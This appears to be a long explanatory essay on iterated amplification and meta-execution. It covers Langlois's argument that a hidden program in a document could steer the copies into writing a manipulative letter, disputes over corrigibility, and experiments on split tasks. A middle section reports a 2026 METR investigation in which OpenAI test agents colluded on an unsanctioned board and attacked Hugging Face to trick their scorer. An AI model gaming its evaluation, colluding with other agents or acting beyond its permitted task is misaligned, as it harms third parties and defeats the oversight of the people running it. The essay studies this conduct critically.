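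Christiano accepted that, besides being sensible, the overseer has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause incorrigibility and avoid them. He thought a sufficiently paranoid existing human might conceivably manage this, but realistically he expected it to go well only because he expected progress on the theory.

Readers' trouble with Christiano's example suggests that overseers would have a lot to learn. Dai wrote that the example had confused both him and Saunders, and guessed that it had confused more than 80 per cent of other readers too. He had thought it could not be about ignoring uncertainty, because that seemed too obvious a mistake. Christiano admitted that he had been sloppy. He explained that the two questions are a fine way to predict which action the user would judge best, but a bad way to decide what to do. He also expected readers to misunderstand his corrected wording,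 because he did not know exactly what the overseer should do either. Dai and Saunders were unusually careful readers, whose criticisms won $5,000 and $2,000 of Christiano's prize. Overseers could receive training that Dai and Saunders did not have, but somebody first has to work out what to teach them.

### Running any program one step at a time

The remaining $3,000 went to an objection from Langlois that applies even if every copy asks good questions. He argued in *Prize for probable problems* that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning it can run any computer program given enough time and memory. The standard way to show this is to imitate a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. At each step, the machine reads one symbol, and a rule uses that symbol and the machine's current state to determine which symbol to write, which way to move and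 which state to enter next. In meta-execution, one pointer can lead to the tape and another to the machine's position on it, while the copies apply the rules.

A machine with 32 states and two symbols is large enough to run any program. It has 64 combinations of state and symbol, and the rule for each combination chooses among two symbols, two directions and 32 states, which makes 128 possible rules. A copy that sees one combination and its rule therefore has 8,192 possible inputs, or 13 bits, less than half of the roughly 27 bits that Christiano felt safe with. Testers could show a person all 8,192 inputs in a few days and would find nothing that disturbs anyone. But together the copies could still run a program hidden in a document and produce whatever the program's author wanted, such as a letter designed to manipulate the user.

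The framework can run programs, but a particular group won't necessarily run the ones it finds in its input. Langlois thought a useful group probably could be made to, because computer systems often turn out to be Turing complete by accident. His examples include a single processor instruction that only moves data, and return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't change a machine's existing code makes it run fragments of that code in a harmful order. A group that reads a contract has to follow its definitions, conditions and cross-references, which are somewhat like instructions. Langlois also thought that limiting the group's resources wouldn't solve the problem, and a budget of a billion operations leaves room for a long program.

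If he is right, further splitting eventually stops making the group harder to attack. Splitting a computation more finely doesn't change its result, so an input that carries a program could still work as an attack at every level.

Langlois did not produce such an input, and argued instead from what has happened with other systems. Running a program does no damage until another copy trusts the output. A group could work through everything in a contract and still treat the result as a claim by the contract's author. To do so, it would have to track where each pointer came from through millions of steps, each taken by a copy that sees very little. Saunders added that designers might have to accept the weakness and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or rarely succeed. Christiano called the objection an intuition pump for why security amplification is probably harder than it seems, but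 did not answer it in the thread.

### Bureaucracies and message boards

In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano wrote, "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He said amplification would not automatically preserve alignment. Options included requiring something stronger than alignment from each agent and changing how amplification combines them.

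Years later, a reader of his essay on security amplification asked why people so rarely discussed it any more. Another replied that it sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well. The comparison describes the problem fairly but gives little indication of how likely failure is. Amplification also differs from human bureaucracies in scale. If each agent asks two subquestions, 100 rounds approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Designers could give all of them an elaborate procedure for roughly the effort of writing it once, while a human organisation has to train every employee. Amplification therefore has room for more checks than any government office, but these differences also make experience with offices a poor guide to whether the checks would work.

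METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large real case of AI agents influencing one another, although nobody designed it as an organisation. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

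Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack took part in it. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Participation had been about 20 per cent before one agent confirmed an early success. Some agents handed out work to others, and some pressed agents with little budget left to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. The finer counts are estimates, because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable.

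Many of these agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, usually because their tasks were accidentally impossible, so this was not a case of corrigible agents going wrong only in combination. The agents also knew what they were joining, unlike the copies in Christiano's example, which each take a step that looks harmless. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) stresses that these were completely separate agents. Many ran for days, and they could read whatever the others posted. In an amplification tree, a copy gets one question and a limited budget, and deals only with the copy that asked and the ones it consults.

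The case is better evidence for Christiano's first worry, since a project that one agent found promising soon occupied hundreds. But we can't tell from it how much of this the messages caused. According to Ryan Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), most of the activity came from one internal model, so the agents shared many dispositions and might have made the same choice separately. The jump in participation after the early success suggests that messages at least determined what they worked on and when. A tree has no public board, so one copy would have to pass a bad idea to the next, until distillation gave it to all of them at once.

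## What is lost when nobody sees the whole question

Even if a group of copies reliably tries to help, it may not be good at helping, because people know a lot that they can't put into words. A fluent translator understands a sentence as soon as she reads it. If she sees only a word or two at a time, she can't use that ability, and she may be unable to explain it to anyone else.

In *Universality and security amplification*, the essay in which he argued that simple questions are probably safe, Christiano describes someone who has seen many English phrases with their French translations and has learned to predict one from the other. The skill may only be usable by running it on a phrase, in which case splitting the task loses the skill. Christiano accepted this example, which came from Wei Dai, but proposed splitting tasks anyway and losing such skills. After enough rounds, he wrote, the system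 might know no French at all and have to suggest consulting a dictionary.

In April 2018, Dai argued that the loss would extend to the ability to help people. His argument in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* runs as follows:

1. People can use many of their skills only by applying them to a whole input of the kind they learned from.
2. Splitting the input into small pieces therefore takes those skills away from the overseer.
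3. Understanding what someone means, and helping them in a way that keeps them in control, depend on skills of this kind.
4. An overseer who sees only small pieces will therefore take language too literally, miss ambiguities and judge badly what the user would want.
5. The system could try to learn these skills from people outside it, but large questions might corrupt those people, and small ones would not bring out what they know.
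6. So there is no clear way for the system to learn corrigibility safely.

To support the third step, Dai described what he does when he tries to be corrigible. He builds a picture of the user from what he knows about her and about people in general, and uses it to work out what she means. Then he looks for an action that balances her request, her morals and, above all, her control over the outcome. He can't directly observe much of the information and judgement he uses, so he couldn't write them down as instructions for copies who each read about ten words.

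Christiano had already accepted the first two steps, at least for some skills. He disputed how much of the lost skill a large enough group could rebuild, and whether an agent needs that skill to be corrigible.

### Translating a sentence that nobody reads

Suppose a bilingual overseer has to translate "L'avocat est cuit". *Avocat* means lawyer or avocado, and *cuit* means cooked or, informally, done for. If the previous sentence was about a trial, she writes "The lawyer is done for" and may not notice that she had a choice.

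In meta-execution, the translator sees only "Translate the sentence [x] from French to English". She asks one copy what [x] means and another to express that meaning in English. A copy that sees only *avocat* lists two meanings, and a copy that sees only *est cuit* lists two more. Another copy considers the four combinations, without reading any French, and rejects the one in which a lawyer is literally cooked. To choose among the other three, a copy has to ask whether the previous sentence, [y], was about a court or a kitchen. The group can get the right answer only if its members think to ask about idioms and context, which the fluent reader understood without asking.

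Christiano thought a naive version of this approach would probably work. Given a phrase, copies would ask whether it is an idiom, or whether a rule of grammar builds its meaning from the meanings of its parts. They could look up similar constructions in a database of sentences, and test a candidate meaning by asking for its most surprising consequences. With more amplification, the descriptions of meaning would become richer and include features such as connotation. He said his confidence came from a game in which one person names a task that seems hard to split and the other tries to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck.

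Dai wanted to see a whole path through such a tree, and supplied a sentence with a subtle ambiguity. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and ends "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano sketched a procedure for finding its meaning:

1. The first copy receives a pointer to the list of words and goes through every way of cutting the list in two.
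2. For each cut, it asks for the most plausible meanings of the first part and of the second part, and how plausible each one is.
3. It pairs every meaning of the first part with every meaning of the second, and asks what the two would mean together and how plausible that is.
4. To judge plausibility, other copies consider what would follow if the meaning were true, how likely anyone is to want to express it, and what other wording that person might have chosen.

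The sentence has 20 words, so it can be cut in two at 19 places. If every part had five possible meanings, the first copy alone would have 19 × 25 = 475 pairs of meanings to ask about. The copies that receive the parts do the same with shorter phrases. If they continued down to single words and never reused an answer, they would ask for the meaning of a phrase 3¹⁹ times, or about 1.2 billion, although the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words. A distilled model that had learned to interpret short phrases could therefore avoid nearly all of this work, but the linguistic skills involved may be harder to learn than translation itself.

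One of the cuts falls between the two halves quoted above. The first half refers to some of the undisciplined children, the second describes what they couldn't do, and together they mean that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, though perhaps the others could. Christiano took the second reading to be that the undisciplined children in general tended to be unable to sit still. His procedure doesn't produce this reading by combining the parts. He thought the group would have to go a lot deeper, either by finding the unusual usage in a very large database or by searching through nearby meanings that a speaker might have confused with the literal one. He allowed that a full analysis might find another grammatical route to it.

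Plenty of fluent readers would miss the second reading too, so the example doesn't prove that splitting does worse than a person. It does support Dai's claim that a literal-minded overseer may misread something without realising it. The copies find the literal meaning early and it looks complete, so nothing in it prompts them to start the extensive search that would find the other one. A person who knew the teacher might pick up the intended meaning from his tone or from what he had said before, without searching.

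Dai later said that Christiano's quick sketch lacked the detail he had hoped for. He also doubted that people working on such small inputs would contribute anything beyond executing an algorithm by hand, as "human transistors".

### Reducing a picture to single pixels

Recognising what a picture shows is an even clearer case of a skill that people can't explain, and Christiano had some evidence that a group could rebuild it. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders quotes Christiano's account of playing three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image that the judge can't see. One debater says that the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and defends this by claiming that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree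 about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at.

Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. Every move in the debate links a claim to simpler ones, so he thought amplification could follow the links in reverse, from pixels to edges to ears to "cat".

Starting from the pixels without a proposed answer takes much more work than debating one. Suppose an image has a million pixels and every claim rests on ten simpler ones. A debate follows one disputed claim at each level and reaches a pixel after six steps. A group that starts from the pixels may have to settle more than a million claims, and it also needs to know which ones are worth considering. In the debate game, the debaters decide which claims to consider by looking at the picture.

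The agents in the first machine experiment had the same advantage of seeing the complete image, according to OpenAI's account of the work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used a classifier as a judge of handwritten digits. When competing agents chose the pixels it saw, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four pixels and from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six.

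In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later version of the experiment, the judge sees four of an image's 36 squares, and its accuracy depends heavily on which four. On handwritten digits it was right 60.6 per cent of the time with random squares and 99.2 per cent with ideal ones, as often as a classifier that saw the whole image. The researchers found the ideal squares by taking that classifier's answer and picking the squares that made the judge most confident in it. Four squares can therefore be enough to convey an answer that someone already has, which is easier than working it out from separate squares. With judges trained for their task, debate between opposing agents did only about as well as letting one agent choose all the squares.

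People may be unable to put some distinctions into words at all. A commenter on Saunders's essay gave the example of two people who look alike. Friends can tell their photographs apart without being able to say what the difference is, so a debater would have no simpler claim to offer. Measurements might reveal a difference that the friends can't name, but the group would then be using a new method instead of relying on what people know.

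Saunders draws a similar conclusion about low-bandwidth oversight in general. He thinks humans have to work out how to reason explicitly and the AI then learns from that, so the AI is no longer simply learning to reason from humans. Another commenter saw a possible advantage in this, because explicit reasoning is easier to predict and people often prefer it to their own hunches. He thought the scheme's prospects depended on whether groups that reason explicitly can match a person who thinks intuitively for a long time, and that the scheme is in serious trouble if they can't do so even with enormous budgets.

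### Literal-minded but corrigible

Christiano's main reply was that an agent can be corrigible without understanding its user well. Dai had read "corrigible" broadly, as requiring a roughly human-level ability to model the user and notice ambiguities. He had some reason to, because Christiano had written in a 2017 essay on the subject that a corrigible agent helps people make better decisions and clarify their preferences. Christiano explained that he had meant helping as well as the agent can, with no minimum standard. On this narrow reading, a corrigible agent may misunderstand what the user wants, but it doesn't try to keep her uninformed or stop her from correcting it.

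Suppose a user writes "clear out my old files" and a literal-minded assistant deletes last year's tax records. On the broad reading of corrigibility, the assistant is not corrigible, because a person would have known better. On the narrow reading, it has only made a mistake, like the imagined AI that hacked into Dai's bank, so long as it doesn't hide what it deleted. Christiano thinks designers have a better chance of ruling out concealment, because concealment requires the agent to take active steps. He doesn't think anyone can rule out misunderstandings in general.

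Dai accepted that he had seriously misunderstood the term "corrigibility" and added a note to his essay. He wanted to publish a proper correction but couldn't say what the term meant. Christiano had no simple definition either. He called the essay a reasonable response to his public writing and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his current best guess about how amplification could work.

The two also discussed what Christiano meant by alignment, and that conversation led to *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, which uses the word just as narrowly. An AI that makes a moral error can therefore still count as aligned, as can the robot that guesses the wrong colour for the wall.

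Christiano planned to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, find out whether that leads an agent towards behaviour people want, and make the agent competent enough for this to happen. He thought Dai's concerns applied mostly to competence. If so, the third step of Dai's argument no longer leads to the sixth, because an agent could lack social understanding and still leave its user in control. The fourth step still holds. Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning, meaning a few simple questions from which sophisticated thought might grow, could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors.

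The narrow reading also has an unclear boundary. Dai imagined an AI that works out what its user wants fairly well but fails to realise that she would object to simulating minds that suffer. Christiano counted this as an aligned AI making a moral error. Dai replied that some errors must be too serious for anyone to say the AI was still trying to do what the user wanted, and asked where the line was. Christiano had no formal definition. His usage suits the induction from one agent to the next, but an AI that is aligned in this sense can still lose a user's only copy of a document.

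Saunders suggested separating intent from consequences. Intent corrigibility means the system doesn't deliberately pursue bad outcomes. Consequence corrigibility means its actions leave people in control. Suppose a user doesn't mind robbing a bank as long as she stays out of prison, and the AI picks a plan it believes the police won't discover. If it underestimates the police and she goes to prison, she has lost control, although the AI never meant her to. Saunders thought iterated amplification needs a worst-case guarantee about intent and is claimed to provide one. He thought no system with limited computing power could give a worst-case guarantee about consequences, and for those the scheme is meant only to do well on average.

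Increasing the overseer's bandwidth helps one of these aims and hurts the other. An overseer allowed to read a great deal could be competent and could predict which actions leave people in control, but an attack might corrupt its intentions. A tightly restricted overseer might keep good intentions but be too limited to avoid harmful mistakes. Saunders didn't know whether an intermediate bandwidth would be good enough for both aims.

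He thought preparation gave one reason for hope. Copies have little time and information when they answer, but people could spend as long as they liked beforehand training the overseer, writing a manual of ways in which small questions can mislead, and trying to provoke mistakes. A commenter still worried that in the early rounds, when the tree is weak and no copy has any context, a deceptive action that a person would recognise at a glance might get a high rating. The commenter suggested a test in which a malicious expert recommends such actions in a simulated environment and the tree has to catch every one. The test would have measured how much of the problem remains under the narrower definition, but the reply was that there were no plans to run it.

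### Learning from people outside the system

Christiano expected the system's understanding of people to grow with amplification. He hoped to find a core that avoids incorrigible optimisation from the start and gets better at modelling users and noticing ambiguity as it receives more computing time and information. He wasn't optimistic about finding one that was already good at those two tasks.

He imagined that the system would store what it learned about a user's values as a tree of messages. One message might record that in situations like [x] she mostly cares about [y], but that this could change if an action affected any of [z]. The bracketed letters are pointers to further trees, which would include everything the group knew about when she might change her mind.

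Dai pointed out that the system would lack people's expectations about one another, which are partly inherited and partly learned, and their way of learning values, which nobody understands well enough to write down. He thought this would make an AI of roughly human ability either much less useful than a human assistant, because it would have to refuse many requests, or substantially more dangerous. Christiano disagreed, because he expected an AI's skill at modelling people to depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and how the model used it, and hardly at all on how amplification began. But distillation trains the model to reproduce the tree's answers, so extra capacity won't help until the tree can produce good answers about people.

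Dictionaries, translated texts and human translators could supply some of what the tree lacks. Christiano acknowledged that using outside information carries risks, and said that it doesn't remove the problem but may isolate it from the agent's training. For example, if a strange passage corrupts a human translator, the system gets some bad translations to evaluate, but the overseer it learns to reason from is unharmed.

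In the fifth step, Dai argues that this only moves the dilemma to the outsiders, since large questions may corrupt them and small ones teach too little. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that large questions are unsafe. When someone asked Dai why size was the key issue, someone pointed out in another reply that simplicity is only one of many reasons to consider an input safe. A translator who reads a newspaper article takes in far more than a low-bandwidth overseer could, and translators do this every day without turning against their clients. The system could learn a lot about ordinary language from ordinary texts. The dilemma returns when the system needs a judgement about something unfamiliar, such as the moral status of a new kind of mind, because then the outsider has no more relevant experience than the overseer.

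On questions like that, Christiano said, the system can admit ignorance or defer to another process. Dai answered that it would first have to recognise its limits, which is difficult for a system that improvises its methods and has no theory of when they work. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors may be hard, but saw no reason to predict systematic overconfidence. He acknowledged that his approach might lead to a world where dangerous misunderstandings are more common, or where moral progress falls behind other progress.

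### Knowing when to ask

A user can correct a misunderstanding only if she hears about it in time. The commenter zhukeepa, who later wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, therefore argued that the essential skill is recognising which actions matter. He proposed calling an AI "high-impact calibrated" if it has a probability of at least 1 − ε of flagging any action its user would consider high-impact. With ε = 0.01, an AI that considers 1,000 such actions could fail to flag ten of them, any of which might be catastrophic.

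zhukeepa doubted that an AI could learn this without sharing much of the user's way of seeing things. One of his examples, which he said was real, was a socially awkward man who brought slips of paper with clever replies to his dates and read from them when he was stuck. A friend can easily tell him to stop using the slips, but it is much harder to explain what is wrong with them in a way that prevents similar mistakes. zhukeepa feared that a user's judgement would be badly distorted if it had to pass through many well-meaning assistants like this man.

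Christiano replied that such examples show people have a lot of unspoken knowledge, but not that an AI needs that knowledge to be safe. Noticing that a decision is important takes much less skill than making it well. If an agreement would restrict everything a person does from then on, a simple argument about irreversibility is enough to show that someone should check with her first. He thought zhukeepa was imagining an AI that is brilliant in some ways and implausibly stupid in others. Dai asked why that was implausible, since meta-execution might need many more rounds to become good at understanding people than at other tasks.

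Christiano's reply works well for the deleted files, because an assistant doesn't need to know anything about its user's life to see that permanent deletion can't be undone. It works less well when the danger looks ordinary. A simulation that contains suffering minds may look like any other large computing job, and the AI would need to know what makes it different to flag it. Christiano thinks such subtle, honest but catastrophic mistakes are rare, and a much smaller problem than AI that works against its users. He believed zhukeepa thought they were extremely common. Neither had data on how common these mistakes are, which largely determines how much the literal-minded overseer matters.

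### Finding the mistake in the tree

A system's literal-mindedness would matter less if it learned from its mistakes. Neural networks learn through gradient descent, which calculates how each of the network's internal numbers contributed to an error and adjusts them all slightly. Dai asked what would replace gradient descent in iterated amplification. If a customer sends back a bad translation, something has to find the part of a huge tree of subtasks that caused the error. The overseer's way of answering questions is also fixed.

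Saunders suggested tracing errors backwards. If the final translation contains a wrong word, the system finds the copy that produced it and checks the inputs that copy received from others. If one of those inputs was wrong, the search continues from there. Dai's counterexample was an ambiguous sentence for which one large subtree estimates the probability of meaning A and another estimates the probability of meaning B. If the system chose A and the customer says B was right, the fault could lie almost anywhere in either subtree.

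A programmer debugging translation software can use her feeling for language to judge whether intermediate results make sense. A group that splits the task into pieces loses this ability. According to Dai, the group would need an even bigger tree to debug the first one, and it would also have to cope with distillation having replaced most of the branches with a model.

Saunders then proposed something closer to gradient descent. At each point in the tree, a copy would ask how every subanswer could change to make the result more correct, and pass the suggested changes down. A single pass visits each point once, so it takes about as much computation as running the tree. But if a point has ten subanswers that might be wrong in any combination, the copy there faces 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possibilities. Saunders hoped that copies would understand the steps well enough to ignore most of these possibilities.

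He also described how the system might learn that vases break. A copy looks up vases in a shared store of background knowledge, finds nothing, and goes on to break the vase. After the complaint, another process works out that the fact "vases are breakable" would have led to a better decision, and adds it to the store. Next time, the copy finds the fact and takes more care. The difficult step is working out which fact to add, because each copy understands only a small part of the original decision.

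Christiano didn't expect to use a mechanism like this. When something goes wrong, he would add the case to a dataset of experiences, or use amplification to update a short summary of them, and trust some process to make decisions from that record, though he wasn't sure what the process should look like. Saunders replied that it would still have to connect experiences with decisions. If every decision in a tree of a million had to consult 10,000 stored cases, one answer would take ten billion comparisons. A summary would take less computation, but something has to write it and select what to include.

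The record may also lack the concept that explains the mistakes. Dai's example was implicature, what a speaker suggests without saying, as when "some" suggests "not all". If the overseer has never heard of implicature, the system may collect thousands of mistranslations without identifying what they have in common. It could recover by inventing the concept, but Dai pointed out that this makes the scheme hard to criticise, because its defenders can answer any failure by saying that a system able to do science would discover whatever it was missing.

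Christiano didn't want to rely on that answer. He measured iterated amplification against an AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that turn out well. Such an AI handles language without doing linguistic research, and he wanted iterated amplification to find and use the same mechanism safely. Sometimes the mechanism may be a rule that works for no visible reason, and the only way to find it may be trial and error. He called searching for trees that perform well "scary business", because it brings back all the usual problems of machine learning. He had turned to imitation because of one of those problems, which is that a system selected for good results may achieve them in ways nobody intended.

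This leaves the second half of Dai's fourth step without a good answer. A literal-minded overseer could be an acceptable starting point if the system had a safe way to find out what it had misunderstood, but Christiano and Saunders only outlined one. Dai wanted experiments and sent his essay to Andreas Stuhlmüller, hoping Ought would run some. He also suspected that clear results would take more amplification than a project of Ought's size could manage.

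## What experiments with split tasks have found

Dai wanted experiments because he and Christiano were arguing about trees of people that nobody had built. Researchers have since built small ones, some with people and some with models. Most of these experiments test competence, meaning whether a group that splits up a task gets the right answers. Christiano designed meta-execution for security, and testing that would require giving the group inputs meant to mislead or corrupt it and checking whether it still works properly.

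### The full loop on toy problems

Christiano and colleagues ran the complete loop in 2018 on five problems, including the repeated shuffle. In each problem, X receives a list of facts, such as the links in a network, and answers questions about them. A hand-written program splits the questions in place of H.

| Problem | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where does an item land after k repetitions? | Ask twice about half as many repetitions | 7,000 |
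| Linked definitions | What is the value of one variable out of 64? | Look up its definition and ask for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Pattern totals | What do the values of all strings that match a pattern add up to? | Fill in one blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Connected groups | Which label belongs to the group of points that contains this one? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
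| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Find the next point on the way and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

For example, the pattern 0??1??, in which each question mark stands for either digit, matches 16 strings. H asks X for the totals over 00?1?? and 01?1??, which match eight strings each, and adds them. X learns to give the total for the whole pattern directly.

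On the shortest-path problem, H asks X the same question that H is trying to answer. To find the next point on the path, H asks X for a guess, gets a second candidate by asking again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever one X estimates is closer to the destination. In HCH, a Hugh who passed on his own question would start an endless chain, but here X can already make a guess from earlier training, and H only has to improve on it.

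For comparison, the researchers trained models by ordinary supervised learning, showing them the correct answers. Models trained by iterated amplification learned to solve the problems almost as quickly, although they took somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Iterated amplification also needed far less outside help, with at most 24,000 calls to H, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for supervised learning.

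These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from answers it helped to produce, with no outside score, but they are weak evidence about real tasks. The programmers knew in advance how to split every question, and H received the true answer whenever it asked for a single fact. They also chose a range of training questions that covered every subquestion H would ask, and someone would have to arrange this separately for a real task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can split interesting questions.

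These experiments did not test security either, but their design shows how distillation can undo the protection that comes from working in small pieces. H looked at only a few facts at a time, but X read the whole list before answering. If the list had contained something harmful, X would have read it even if H never did.

### People who each see one piece

Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people from AI research organisations used its web application, Mosaic, and decided for themselves how to split each question (Ought, 2018). In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and they usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few.

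Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It called splitting "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but suspected that it had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem. The time limit had made people frantic, so Ought planned to limit the amount of text instead, for instance to 400 characters per piece. That is about 70 words, or seven times what Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer could read.

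Another of its experiments limited time but not information. Between September and November 2018, about 100 programmers took turns on puzzles that combine mathematics and programming. Each player had ten minutes, then passed all the notes and code to someone who had not seen the puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that the players solved four of the 40 puzzles.

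This result is less bad than it sounds, because many of the chains stopped before they had a fair chance of solving their puzzle. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans think the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for beginners, but they did not run a rigorous comparison.

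The longest chain is more informative. Its 41 players could have spent almost seven hours on the puzzle together, and it failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code. The mistake was never fixed because the puzzle and the program were too large for anyone to check in ten minutes. This is a small example of Dai's worry about finding the error in a tree, since finding a mistake may take more context than making it.

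One player recalled that reading the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left him a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Splitting the puzzle well evidently helped, but someone had to understand it well enough to split it.

Ought's work also came close to demonstrating Langlois's point that meta-execution can run any program. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, built a question-answering system that records how a person handles each step and repeats it. According to Ought, he worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which one can write any program. After that, the system could evaluate every other expression without him, including ones that run forever. Elkins did this on purpose, whereas Langlois feared that a hostile document could get a group to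 do it by accident, so the demonstration shows that acquiring the ability takes little human work but doesn't measure the danger.

### Choosing between an honest and a malicious expert

In March 2019, Ought began asking groups to choose between two answers instead of producing one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing an answer to any interesting question had required enormous trees, and that checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

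In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what an album reviewer thought of the music, but could read at most 650 characters, or a little over 100 words. Two experts who could read the whole review each proposed an answer. One was honest, while the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, each answered by both experts. A different judge, who could also ask questions, then decided which expert's reply to believe.

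This experiment comes closest to the test a commenter wanted Saunders to run, in which a tree has to catch a malicious adviser. It measures whether a group can resist a liar, which is part of security. But the liar only wanted a wrong verdict about an album. The experiment did not measure attacks in Christiano's sense, which would make the judge stop cooperating.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. Players trying to win mostly found tricks that suited this game's rules, rather than the good strategies Ought had expected. Even skilled judges sometimes misread a question, so several people had to work on each piece. The trees also became too large again. In one, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions in 195 separate assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single branch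 to explore, which makes the game much more like a debate and saves work in the same way.

The following year, Ought (2020) published a simpler experiment with complete results. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert also built an argument for the claim from quotations and smaller claims, and another expert chose quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step seemed good enough.

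| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that arguments help and that longer ones help more, because Ought chose the thresholds for accepting a step after seeing the data. With two other settings, accuracy on the longest arguments fell to 59 and 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. Ought also found no clear difference between the two kinds of argument, even though some judges of the longer ones saw more text. That comparison is the most important one for Christiano's proposal, which needs another layer of splitting to improve the result.

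The mistakes show what the judges missed by not reading the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe either teenagers or immature adults. The review made clear elsewhere that the activists were older, for instance by mentioning that one had graduated from college, but no short quotation could convey this. Judges also often failed to notice that an argument lacked evidence it needed, and the opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations.

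The experiment tests resistance to misleading arguments to some extent, since someone had to argue for every false claim. But the people who argued for them worked for Ought, knew the purpose of the study, and had chosen claims to suit the method. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the post that announced the results, Wei Dai later wrote that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive" and asked whether any others had followed.

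### Summarising a book without reading it

OpenAI had more success with larger pieces and a task that is easy to divide. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of these summaries, and repeats this until only one summary is left. Each step is meant to make the text five to ten times shorter, so a book of 100,000 words might shrink to 15,000, then 2,000 and finally 300.

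As in iterated amplification, people supplied the standard for a good summary. They wrote summaries of single passages or chose the better of two, and later did the same for summaries of summaries. They never had to read the book. Collecting the same number of judgements from people who had read each book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, ratings that people's summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries scored much lower than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

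Encouragingly, a model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them summarized whole books about as well as one trained on every level. But further training on the full tree of summaries made the largest model noticeably worse, and whole-book summaries scored lower than the output of any individual step because mistakes accumulated.

Splitting the task caused some mistakes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Better subquestions could fix this, just as asking about the previous sentence settles whether a French *avocat* is a lawyer or an avocado. Themes are a harder problem. If resentment between two characters grows through small details over many chapters, each detail may be too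 minor for its chapter's summary, so the copy that writes the final summary receives none of them.

These pieces were also very large by Christiano's standards. The model could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words of English, or 150 times the ten words that a low-bandwidth overseer may read. Wu and colleagues never distilled the tree into a model that goes straight from a book to its summary. That would have required a model that could take in much more text at once, and would have saved little computation because most of it is spent on the original passages. The study therefore tests competence on a real task with human judgement, but it omits distillation, which is half of the loop, and does not address security.

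### Tasks whose pieces exist in advance

The Towers of Hanoi run could use far smaller pieces because the puzzle has a known solution that works one move at a time. In a standard version of this solution, the player moves the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the remaining turns makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With this rule, the last move and the current position are enough to find the next move. Meyerson and colleagues therefore did not have to work out how to split the task.

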